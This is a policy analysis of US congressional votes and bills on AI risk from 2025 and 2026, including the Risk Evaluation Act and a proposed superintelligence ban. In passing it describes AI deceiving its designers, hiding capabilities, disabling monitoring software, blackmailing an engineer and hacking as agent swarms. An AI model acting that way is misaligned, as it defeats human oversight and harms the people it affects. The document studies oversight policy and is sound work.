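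The Senate then passed the whole bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House approved the Senate's version on July 3. Inside Privacy reported that all House Democrats and two Republicans voted against it, and that Trump signed it the next day.

| Recorded vote | Result | The moratorium at that point | Votes of the five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage, May 22 (Roll 145) | 215–214, one present | In the bill | Greene yes |
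| Senate amendment to strike it, July 1 (Vote 363) | 99–1 | The only question | Blumenthal, Hawley, Murphy and Sanders yes |
| Senate passage, July 1 | 51–50 | Gone | No bearing on AI rules |
| Final House passage, July 3 (Roll 190) | 218–214 | Gone | No bearing on AI rules |

We did not confirm how each of the five voted on final passage. Those votes are not relevant here because by then the bill no longer stopped states from regulating AI.

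### Why 99 votes reveal so little

A vote helps identify worried members only if they were more likely than their colleagues to vote that way. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Suppose that five of the 100 senators feared extinction and all five voted to strike it. A randomly chosen yes voter would then have a 5 in 99 chance, or about 5.1 percent, of being one of the five, compared with 5 percent for a randomly chosen senator. A yes vote is therefore almost no evidence that a senator feared extinction.

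If the same five senators had voted yes on a different measure and only 15 others had joined them, the chance that a given yes vote came from one of the five would be 5 in 20, or 25 percent. This is why losing votes are often more informative than landslides. As far as we know, nobody forced a losing vote on AI risk in 2025.

Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke just before the roll call, and neither mentioned superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. Blackburn argued that Congress had shown it could not legislate on emerging technology. She said it had not passed online privacy rules or two bills on AI copies of people's voices and work, while the states had protected children and entertainers. She argued similarly afterwards in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, whose full title names children, creators and conservatives as the winners.

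Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had cosponsored the amendment and talked about consumers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said states could fight robocalls and deepfakes and pass safety laws for self-driving vehicles. She had also rejected the five-year compromise, which she thought failed to protect children or consumers and saw as a giveaway to technology companies, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

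Republicans had practical reasons as well. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and that others did not want to put popular internet grants at risk. A majority of Republican governors had written to Congress against the clause. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, led that effort and celebrated the result as a victory for governors. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also lobbied against the clause. One Florida mother said it would let AI companies sell "dangerous products with impunity". She was referring to products that had already hurt children, so a senator could vote yes because of her concerns without having any view on superintelligence.

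The timing probably increased the majority. Senators had been voting on amendments since Monday morning, and the Washington Times (2025) reported that at 6 a.m. on Tuesday Republican leaders still didn't have the 50 votes they needed for the whole bill. Once Blackburn had left the deal, a senator who liked the moratorium could gain little by defending it and would annoy governors and parents. Cruz apparently reasoned this way, but we can't tell how many others did.

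Later statements by several yes voters fit this explanation. In 2026, Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* described Cruz and Trump as leading a renewed push to override state AI laws. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told the site that she was "normally a states' rights girl" but saw the case for some federal preemption (federal law overriding state law on the same matter). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said preemption could make sense in the long run if it came with strong guardrails. Cruz, Lummis and Warner had all voted to strike the moratorium, so the 99 senators who voted yes did not agree on whether states should have the final say, let alone on extinction.

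#### The vote that might have told us more

A roll call on the five-year compromise would have been more useful for identifying senators who feared loss of control, because they would have had a reason to reject it that many colleagues did not share. The compromise made concessions to senators who cared mainly about children or performers, but none to anyone who wanted states to regulate the most advanced models.

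Cruz withdrew the compromise before the Senate voted on it. A vote would have been an imperfect test, because Cantwell opposed the compromise on behalf of consumers and a strict believer in states' rights would have opposed any pause. But it would at least have divided the senators, and some would have had to explain why the exceptions weren't enough.

### What the vote did protect

There is a good argument that the vote mattered for extinction risk, whatever the senators' motives. Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier AI and showed little sign of passing one. State legislatures were the only US bodies that seemed likely to do so soon. The ten-year ban would have covered the whole period in which many AI companies expected to build AGI. Anyone who believed those companies should have been very keen to keep the states free to act, even if most state laws dealt with other issues.

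Most of the state AI rules at stake probably did not concern catastrophic risk. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and almost 1,000 more proposals pending. Duffy's *US Senate Votes To Strike Controversial AI Regulation Moratorium* gives rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes as examples of what the moratorium would have blocked. But states could also regulate catastrophic risk, as California did with its law on large AI companies, which Scott Wiener promoted.

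We find this argument convincing as a claim about consequences, and it gives a worried senator an excellent reason to vote yes. Sanders's and Murphy's votes are therefore consistent with their statements about control, whether made before or after the vote. If either had voted to keep the moratorium, we would have questioned how seriously he took his own words. But their votes don't show that they acted out of fear, since both also said a lot about jobs and the power of technology companies, and 97 other senators voted the same way.

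The argument is also somewhat weaker against the Senate's version than against the House's. The House's ban applied to every state, while the pause in the Blackburn-Cruz text bound only states that took the new money. A state that wanted to regulate frontier AI could have refused the money and kept its law. Most large AI companies are in California, so if it alone had refused, much of what people worried about loss of control wanted would have been preserved.

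A member who feared extinction could have favored preemption if it came with strict federal rules, since one national licensing system might control dangerous models better than 50 sets of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that organized a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups against the moratorium, objected to freezing state laws "without a serious replacement". That objection would not apply to a federal law that adequately replaced them. The moratorium's supporters offered no such law in 2025, so the choice was between state rules and almost none.

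### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November, this time by seeking to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress nearly always passes. Trump endorsed the idea.

Markey and Warren (2025), both Massachusetts Democrats, asked their Democratic colleagues in a November 20 letter to oppose the entire defense bill if it contained the moratorium. They pointed to the 99 to 1 vote as proof that the Senate had already rejected the idea. Their reasons were children's safety, deepfakes, electricity prices, the environmental cost of data centers, discrimination by algorithms and dangerous technology in workplaces. They mentioned "urgent risks" from AI systems but not the risk of losing control of them.

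The letter went to all Senate Democrats, so it doesn't show what any of the recipients thought. We found no statement about the defense bill from Sanders, Murphy, Hawley, Blumenthal or Greene, though some of them may well have made one. Hawley said in September that he didn't want the moratorium revived, so he very probably opposed its return. Greene's June complaint about states' rights would have applied equally in November. These are guesses based on earlier remarks, and we don't count them as positions on the defense bill.

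The attempt evidently failed, since Cruz and Trump were still seeking preemption in 2026. We found no recorded vote on it. A vote on a defense bill that included preemption would also have been hard to interpret, for much the same reason as the House vote in May. Markey and Warren expected the bill to contain other "poison pills", so a Democrat who voted no might have been objecting to those instead.

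In December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. According to Senator Murphy's office, which opposed the order, states could lose federal funds for adopting AI safeguards. In June, Cruz had proposed putting similar financial pressure on states. Trump's order did not need a vote in Congress, so members who disliked it had to object in other ways. Murphy later joined a bill to repeal it.

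## Bills introduced or promised in 2025

Members approve the wording of the bills they introduce, so a bill can show what its sponsor would do about a danger. Introducing one is still a fairly small commitment, because most bills die in committee, but it reveals more about a senator than joining 98 colleagues in a vote to strike the moratorium.

We found only one bill from 2025 that dealt directly with AI escaping human control, the Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29. As far as we know, neither publicly voiced that fear outside a hearing that year. Sanders and Murphy did, but we found no 2025 bill on the subject from either.

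### What the Risk Evaluation Act covers

The bill applies to any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications, to train. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the threshold is deliberately high so that the bill covers frontier models but not routine commercial AI.

Computing power is easier to measure than danger, and it roughly tracks what a model can do. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computing power, so a dangerous system might fall below the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier AI by then, so the threshold would probably stay at 10²⁶ long after it had stopped covering the right systems.

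The duties apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce. A firm that substantially modified another company's model could therefore have the same duties as the original maker.

Government testers would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, that term covers:

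- loss-of-control scenarios
- the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon
- threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or run the system, for example by hiding what it can do
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- attempts at any of these.

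The item on civil liberties and labor markets is poorly suited to a testing program. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model tries to disable its own off switch, but not whether it will put truckers out of work. Yet this item is the closest to what Hawley and Blumenthal talked about when they launched the bill. The item on scheming matches the danger Bill Foster described in his undated remark about deceptive strategies.

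The bill defines loss of control very broadly, but its definition includes the central case, a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The breadth does little harm because testers would use the definition only to decide what to record. It would matter much more if a finding of loss of control could keep a product off the market.

The definition of superintelligence is narrower than its phrase "match or exceed" suggests, because it also requires autonomy and a potential to evade human oversight, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". It includes systems that someone could easily modify to meet all the conditions.

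### One model from training to release

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each of which performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, and files nothing with the government before it starts. Together the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they pass the 10²⁶ threshold after five million seconds, or about 58 days. By the end of training, the total is roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶.

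The bill would require the company to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy and to hand over whatever the Secretary requests for it. That can include the code, the training data, the software that runs the model, details of its design, and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. With the weights and the software, the government could run its own copy of the model.

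The bill is unclear about when these duties begin. It covers a system that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests day 58 at the earliest. But it treats a company as a developer if it takes "steps to initiate a training run", which suggests day 1. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the company doesn't have to tell the Department that it is training anything, and the Secretary can only request material about models that the Department has heard of.

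Meanwhile, the company can use the model internally. Under the bill, a developer deploys a system when it provides access to it outside the developer's custody, whether by selling it or releasing it as open source. Thousands of employees could therefore use the model to write software or design the next model without breaking the deployment rule.

The Department's testers then try to break the model, using methods at least as strong as those they expect from real attackers. If the model switched off the software that monitors it in three of 100 trials, the testers would record a loss-of-control scenario, and very likely scheming too. They would give the company a formal report on the risks, and the Department would develop recommendations for containing them.

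The company could then release the model anyway. The bill prohibits deployment only if a developer has refused to take part or has withheld something the Secretary requested. It sets no minimum score and doesn't let the Secretary reject a model because of its results.

If the company withheld the weights and released the model, it would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, or about $27 million a day, that minimum is less than 4 percent of revenue, so Biometric Update may have overstated the effect when it judged the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies. However, the bill sets no maximum.

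Hawley and Blumenthal also didn't define what it means to "participate" in the program or set a deadline for the testers to finish. They gave the Department 90 days to create the program, but no start date for the bar on deployment. Read literally, the bill would therefore make it illegal to release a frontier model before there was a program to join.

### The plan for permanent oversight

The testing is meant to help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI, and update it at least once a year. If the Department used all of its 90 days to set up the program, it would have nine months to test models and write the first recommendation.

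The recommendation would have to cover standards, certification, licensing, and whether the government needed a new agency or more money. It would also have to include proposals for automatically monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. The Secretary would have to evaluate whether the tested systems might exceed human oversight, approach superintelligence or pose existential risks to humanity, and set out options for responding if a danger looked imminent.

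Even the nationalization clause only requires the Department to develop options. Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could take over a company or require a license for a model.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bar on deployment has no end date of its own, but it would presumably lapse too, since no company could join a program that had ended.

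At the June hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network urged Congress to create "a classified test and evaluation program" to measure the risks of weaponization and loss of control, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed classified testing for both risks. We found no evidence that Beall or his organization helped write the bill, but the resemblance makes it somewhat more likely that outside experts supplied the bill's frightening language, which the senators left out of their launch statements.

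### The case for the bill

The most detailed endorsement we found came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), one member of its technical governance team, giving their own views, called the bill "an exciting step".

The author argued that officials cannot respond sensibly to a danger they know little about, and that companies know far more about their models than anyone in Washington. Compulsory disclosure would close some of that gap, and the yearly recommendation would regularly bring the results to Congress. The author also liked the bill's focus on scheming, weaponization and loss of control as the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe for civilization. The bill would also set a precedent for making companies bear some cost for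 safety, and might give the United States more credibility in talks with other countries.

The MIRI author took the nationalization clause as a sign that the bill's drafters were serious about superintelligence. Whoever wrote the clause was, but a senator can sponsor a bill without sharing the concern behind every line.

The same author thought the bill had only small flaws, but named two gaps that Congress could fill. The bill does not address superintelligence built abroad, and it would not require companies to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. We think the gap on internal use is the bill's main weakness as a response to loss of control, because a system capable of escaping could do so before its release. The hypothetical model that switched off its monitoring software could have been doing so inside the company for months before any government tester saw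 it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the moratorium, made a more cautious argument. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building, and AI can "supersede human intelligence", then Congress has to get serious about oversight. This argument is hard for the companies to dismiss because it starts from their own predictions. A senator who doubts those predictions but thinks they might be right could also accept it. The argument supports federal oversight in general, but it doesn't show that tests at the Department of Energy would keep anyone safe.

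The choice of the Department of Energy has some logic because, as Biometric Update pointed out, it runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience of national security research. But *Review* (2025), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted that the bill provides no new funding, so the Department would have to pay for the testers out of its existing budget.

### The case against it

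*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would make developers spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping" their tools, which would hold America back in its race with China. It also argues that Hawley's fear of imminent job losses is overblown. It quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

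Ball's description goes further than the text. A company that cooperates may release its model regardless of the test results, and Reason was wrong to write that the Department would have to approve models first. But gaps in the drafting give Ball's worry some basis. A Secretary who wanted to stop a model could keep requesting material, or declare that the company had not finished participating, and the company would risk the daily fine if it released the model anyway. A court might well reject such tactics, but a long lawsuit could delay the release as much as a veto would.

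Chemical Facility Security News took a position between Ball's and the bill's plain text. It noted that the bill gives the Department no power to regulate developers, but argued that mandatory disclosure backed by a penalty was regulation in practice and was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". "Certain" is too strong, since Congress would have to pass the later rules. But the bill does seem likely to lead toward regulation, because the Secretary would have to recommend licensing requirements every year. Supporters such as the MIRI author hoped for that outcome.

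The argument about China depends mainly on how long the tests would take. A two-week delay would hardly decide a race between countries, but a six-month delay might, and the bill doesn't limit how long the tests can last. A company could shorten the wait by sharing its model with the Department during training.

Reason's article called the clauses on superintelligence and nationalization ominous, but then argued about jobs and competitiveness and did not address the concern about loss of control. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary product will see the bill as a burden with little benefit, while someone who thinks there is even a 1 percent chance of losing control will readily accept a few weeks of delay. They could therefore disagree about the bill even if they agreed on every fact about the Department's testing.

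We found no statement on the bill from an AI company or trade association, so we can only guess at the industry's reasons for opposing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before a release. According to Biometric Update, he did not endorse this bill. His proposal would let companies keep their model weights. A developer could reasonably worry about handing them over, because the bill has no rules to protect trade secrets and a government collection of the world's best models would be a target for foreign spies.

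Other critics thought that tests before release would achieve too little. Daniel Ho of Stanford University said that such testing "is important, but it is not enough". He wanted developers to also report harmful incidents after release, so that the government could learn as the technology changed. The bill creates no regular system for such reports.

The bill also faced a political obstacle. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted it with the Trump administration's July AI Action Plan, which put innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of safety rules. Because the Secretary of Energy serves under the president, an administration that disliked regulating AI would have run the tests and written the recommendation if the bill had become law in 2025.

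### What happened to the bill

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and we found no further action on it. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep the moratorium, chairs that committee.

Marsha Blackburn, the senator who had forced the roll call on the moratorium, cosponsored the bill in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her position as chair of a Commerce Committee subcommittee might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June, the tracking site Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral to committee as the latest action. Blackburn was the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members.

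Sanders, who represents Vermont, had not cosponsored the U.S. Senate bill by then, since its cosponsors came only from Connecticut and Tennessee. Murphy represents Connecticut, but a late 2025 record lists Blumenthal as the only Democratic cosponsor. Both men voiced concern about losing control of AI that year, but neither cosponsored the one bill we found that dealt with it. Senators decline to cosponsor for many reasons, and perhaps nobody invited them. Still, signing on would have taken very little effort, so their absence is mild evidence that loss of control was not a priority for either man.

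*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. They argued in their letter that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the harm such systems could do to the country's computer networks. They had not made a similar argument when they launched the bill.

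The bills seemed unlikely to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ends after Election Day. In the Senate, Cruz, a committee chairman, had little reason to advance Hawley's bill because he was writing a rival one with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Semafor described a growing consensus behind the scenes that the rival bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and did not mention loss of control.

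We found no matching bill in the House. The closest is the ATOMIC Act of 2026, from Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* describes another seven-year testing program at the Department of Energy with yearly reports to Congress. The program would cover companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and would protect their trade secrets. Testers would look for deception and unpredictable behavior, but only to assess nuclear risks. Beall's AI Policy Network endorsed the bill.

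### Krishnamoorthi's promised AGI Safety Act

At the June 2025 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. It would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. We found no bill number or text for it, so he probably never introduced it under that name.

His promise was more ambitious than Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act. He told the committee that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". A law that enforced this would have to let some official judge whether a system was safe and stop a company that failed, and the Act grants neither power.

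The proposal would also have been very hard to write. People disagree about which values are human values, and researchers have no accepted test for whether a system shares them. Requiring AGI to obey the law would have been difficult too, because much of the law works by threatening people with prison or fines, which don't deter software. The drafters would probably have had to punish the developer instead, making the proposal a liability bill.

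On the same day, Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. The Washington Times (2025) named Ritchie Torres among the other sponsors. Krishnamoorthi had a bill against Chinese AI but only a plan for addressing the danger he had illustrated with *The Matrix*. This was partly because a ban on government purchases is easy to draft and fits the committee's purpose, and because any bill needed Republican support to advance.

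### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress passed one provision in 2025 that names AGI. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, orders the Secretary of Defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the provision was part of the compromise between House and Senate negotiators.

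*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) provides for a committee led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Most of its other members are senior officers and officials. The committee must prepare a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also study what might lead to AGI, whether adversaries are pursuing it, and how to defend against it.

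The idea for the defense act's committee almost certainly came from Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican whom zroe1 had given a weaker safety label. In July 2025 he introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. We found no source that credits him with the provision in the defense act, but both texts have the same two chairs and essentially the same members. Both also require the committee to be created by April 1, 2026, report by January 31, 2027, and end on December 31, 2027.

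The provision became more cautious before it was enacted. Rounds's bill was mostly about how the Pentagon should adopt AGI and pay for it, including through loans and purchase commitments. It mentioned "ethical and policy guardrails" but did not refer to human control. The law drops the list of financing methods and adds risk mitigation, guardrails to preserve appropriate human decision making, and an assessment of how commanders would keep "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence".

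The clause about overriding AI comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything else we found in 2025 federal law. It covers whether commanders can overrule the military's own systems and imposes nothing on the companies that build frontier models. The law also drops Rounds's definition of AGI without replacing it, so the officers will have to decide for themselves what counts as AGI.

The committee may not accomplish much. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The paper found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, although the law does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to request a briefing and suggest that the committee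 focus on competition with China.

In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth had already written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His subordinates could still write a careful report, but he had told them to move quickly.

We can't tell which members feared AGI from their votes on the defense act, because Section 1535 was one provision in an enormous annual bill. The House budget vote is similarly poor evidence of members' views on the moratorium.

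### The speakers' other bills

The bills we found from other members who had spoken about advanced AI mostly dealt with more familiar harms. We relied mainly on the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, so we may have missed some.

In 2025 Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn proposed heavier penalties for people who use AI to commit financial crimes. Dunn had asked at the June hearing about a model that tried to blackmail an engineer, but their bill is about human criminals. Bill Foster proposed requiring federal officials to disclose when they publish content that AI has generated or altered. His proposal addresses officials who mislead the public with AI, not the deceptive AI systems he warned about.

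Hawley backed the most bills. Besides the Risk Evaluation Act, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, backed a bill that would let people sue when AI products harm them or their children. He joined Blumenthal on the GUARD Act, which would make chatbots verify users' ages. He also introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists under January. Of the four, only the Risk Evaluation Act is about existential threats. The other three match his speeches much better than its clauses on superintelligence do.

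The table compares each bill with the speaker's concerns, including those from hearings and undated interviews. The outcomes are the latest we could find.

| Speaker | Bill or promise in 2025 | Does the text address the stated fear? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Risk Evaluation Act | Partly. It covers jobs, but only through testing and reports, and goes beyond his speeches on loss of control. | In committee; he sought a vote in September 2026 |
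| Blumenthal | Risk Evaluation Act | Yes. It covers infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. | Same |
| Hawley | AI LEAD Act, with Durbin | Yes, on harm to children. It is a liability bill. | Introduced |
| Hawley, Blumenthal | GUARD Act | Yes, on children and chatbots. | Introduced |
| Hawley | Bill to decouple American AI from China | No. It is about China. | Introduced |
| Krishnamoorthi | AGI Safety Act | It would have, by his description. | No bill found |
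| Krishnamoorthi, Torres | No Adversarial AI Act | Only the fear of China. | Introduced |
| Rounds | AGI Steering Committee bill (S. 2604) | No 2025 statement of fear found. It is about adoption and adversaries. | A revised version very probably became section 1535 |
| Lieu, Dunn | AI Fraud Deterrence Act | No. It punishes people who misuse AI. | Introduced |
| Foster | REAL Act | No. It is about disclosure by officials. | Introduced |
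| Sanders | None found on loss of control | – | – |
| Murphy | None found on loss of control | – | – |

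## What the same members did in 2026

Neither Sanders nor Murphy introduced a bill about losing control of AI in 2025. In September 2026, Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which was much stricter than any bill we found from 2025. Murphy backed a narrower bill about hacking by AI agents.

The ban is good evidence that Sanders meant what he wrote in December 2025, but for most other members, statements from 2025 were a poor predictor of who would act. Jay Obernolte, the best-known skeptic in the House, wrote a bill that would let the government halt a dangerous model. Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium, negotiated over another bill on catastrophic risk. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, which gave every member a reason to act regardless of their earlier views.

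### Sanders before the summer

In February Sanders met industry leaders in California and spoke at Stanford University with Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley. Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* describes a speech much like Sanders's 2025 interviews, about truck drivers, fast-food workers and people who depend on AI for emotional support. Sanders again called for a moratorium on new data centers to "slow down the revolution and protect workers". Khanna opposed a moratorium and wanted to "steer" AI instead.

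On March 25, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to impose the moratorium he had first called for in December 2025. In December he had talked about the working class, children and democracy. His Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* gives a broader reason, describing a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The first finding in the office's draft text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites warnings from experts and industry leaders about "catastrophic consequences".

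The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect workers, the environment and humanity from AI.

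This would be a very indirect defense against loss of control. A shortage of new data centers would slow the industry, but a company could legally keep training more powerful models in the ones it already had. If Sanders's main goal in March had been to stop a dangerous model, he would probably have restricted training, as he did six months later.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office listed nine cosponsors for the House version. All are Democrats, and none is among the members whose 2025 remarks we examined. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society" shortly after complaining about electric bills, so the word "existential" is weak evidence that she feared extinction. In June Sanders returned to the question of who benefits from AI, with a bill for a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a sovereign wealth fund.

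### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the ban on September 3 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they introduced it on September 23. In their statement that day, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity", and that it "must be treated as such". He was still citing experts, but he plainly agreed with them, so this is an extinction claim in his own voice by the test we applied to his 2025 remarks. It is less ambiguous than the Guardian column.

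Sanders's main argument to reporters was that if the industry's leaders acknowledged losing control, it was irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Murphy had hinted at this argument in June 2025, when he wrote that AI executives admitted they could not control their machines. Sanders compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic.

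We don't know whether Casar spoke about superintelligence in 2025, so we can't say whether the bill reflects an old concern or a new one.

#### What counts as superintelligence

The bill would ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. It would also ban systems that could "destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government", even if they are not better than people at most things. A system that could only design and spread a lethal virus might therefore be banned.

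The sponsors narrowed the first part of the definition in September. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 statement drops "match" and changes "a broad range" to "most domains". The earlier version would therefore have banned AGI, but this part of the later one probably would not.

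The reference to overthrowing the federal government is strange, since most people don't live under it. But it presumably makes the clause easier to apply, because officials can more easily imagine testing whether a system could disable a government's computer networks than whether it could disempower eight billion people.

The bill would also ban systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams, Casar said on a press call that the bill targeted recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

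Taken literally, a ban on systems that can deceive people might cover many chatbots already on sale. The sponsors probably don't intend this, because they describe a department that would supervise the *removal* of dangerous capabilities, and Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But nobody knows how to train a capable language model that can't deceive, so a strict regulator could use this clause against almost any advanced model.

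#### The pause and the new department

Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act. The hypothetical company with 50,000 chips would reach the pause threshold in less than six days, compared with 58 days for Hawley and Blumenthal's.

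If the bill became law, that company would have to go through several steps before it could release a new model:

1. It would stop work on advanced systems at once, and wait until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.
2. It would obtain a charter from the department, which any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need.
3. It would submit a plan to the department before it began developing the model.
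4. It would get the department's final approval before it deployed the model to the public.

The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout, with advice from a board of experts. It could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. These powers would close the Risk Evaluation Act's gap on internal use.

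The descriptions of the pause give no deadline for ending it, so its length would depend on the administration. Neglecting the department would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted faster AI would have a strong motive to staff it quickly, perhaps with people who would write weak rules. The ban on superintelligence would remain in force either way.

The penalties are also much harsher than Hawley and Blumenthal's daily fine. Certain company decision-makers, and people outside the companies, could spend up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. The sponsors compare these sentences to the existing sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide, a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

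The international clause is weaker because Congress cannot legislate for China. Under it, US policy would be to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now". The Los Angeles Times carried the interview in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

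#### Supporters and objections

The bill has two sponsors, and Khanna is the only cosponsor we found, though we have not seen a complete list. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's November survey, names him. Several employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

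The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the bill on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). This is a weak objection to banning a system that nobody could control, since it might not deliver any of those benefits. It is a much better objection to the pause, which would stop work on many models that are nowhere near superintelligence and might help cure diseases.

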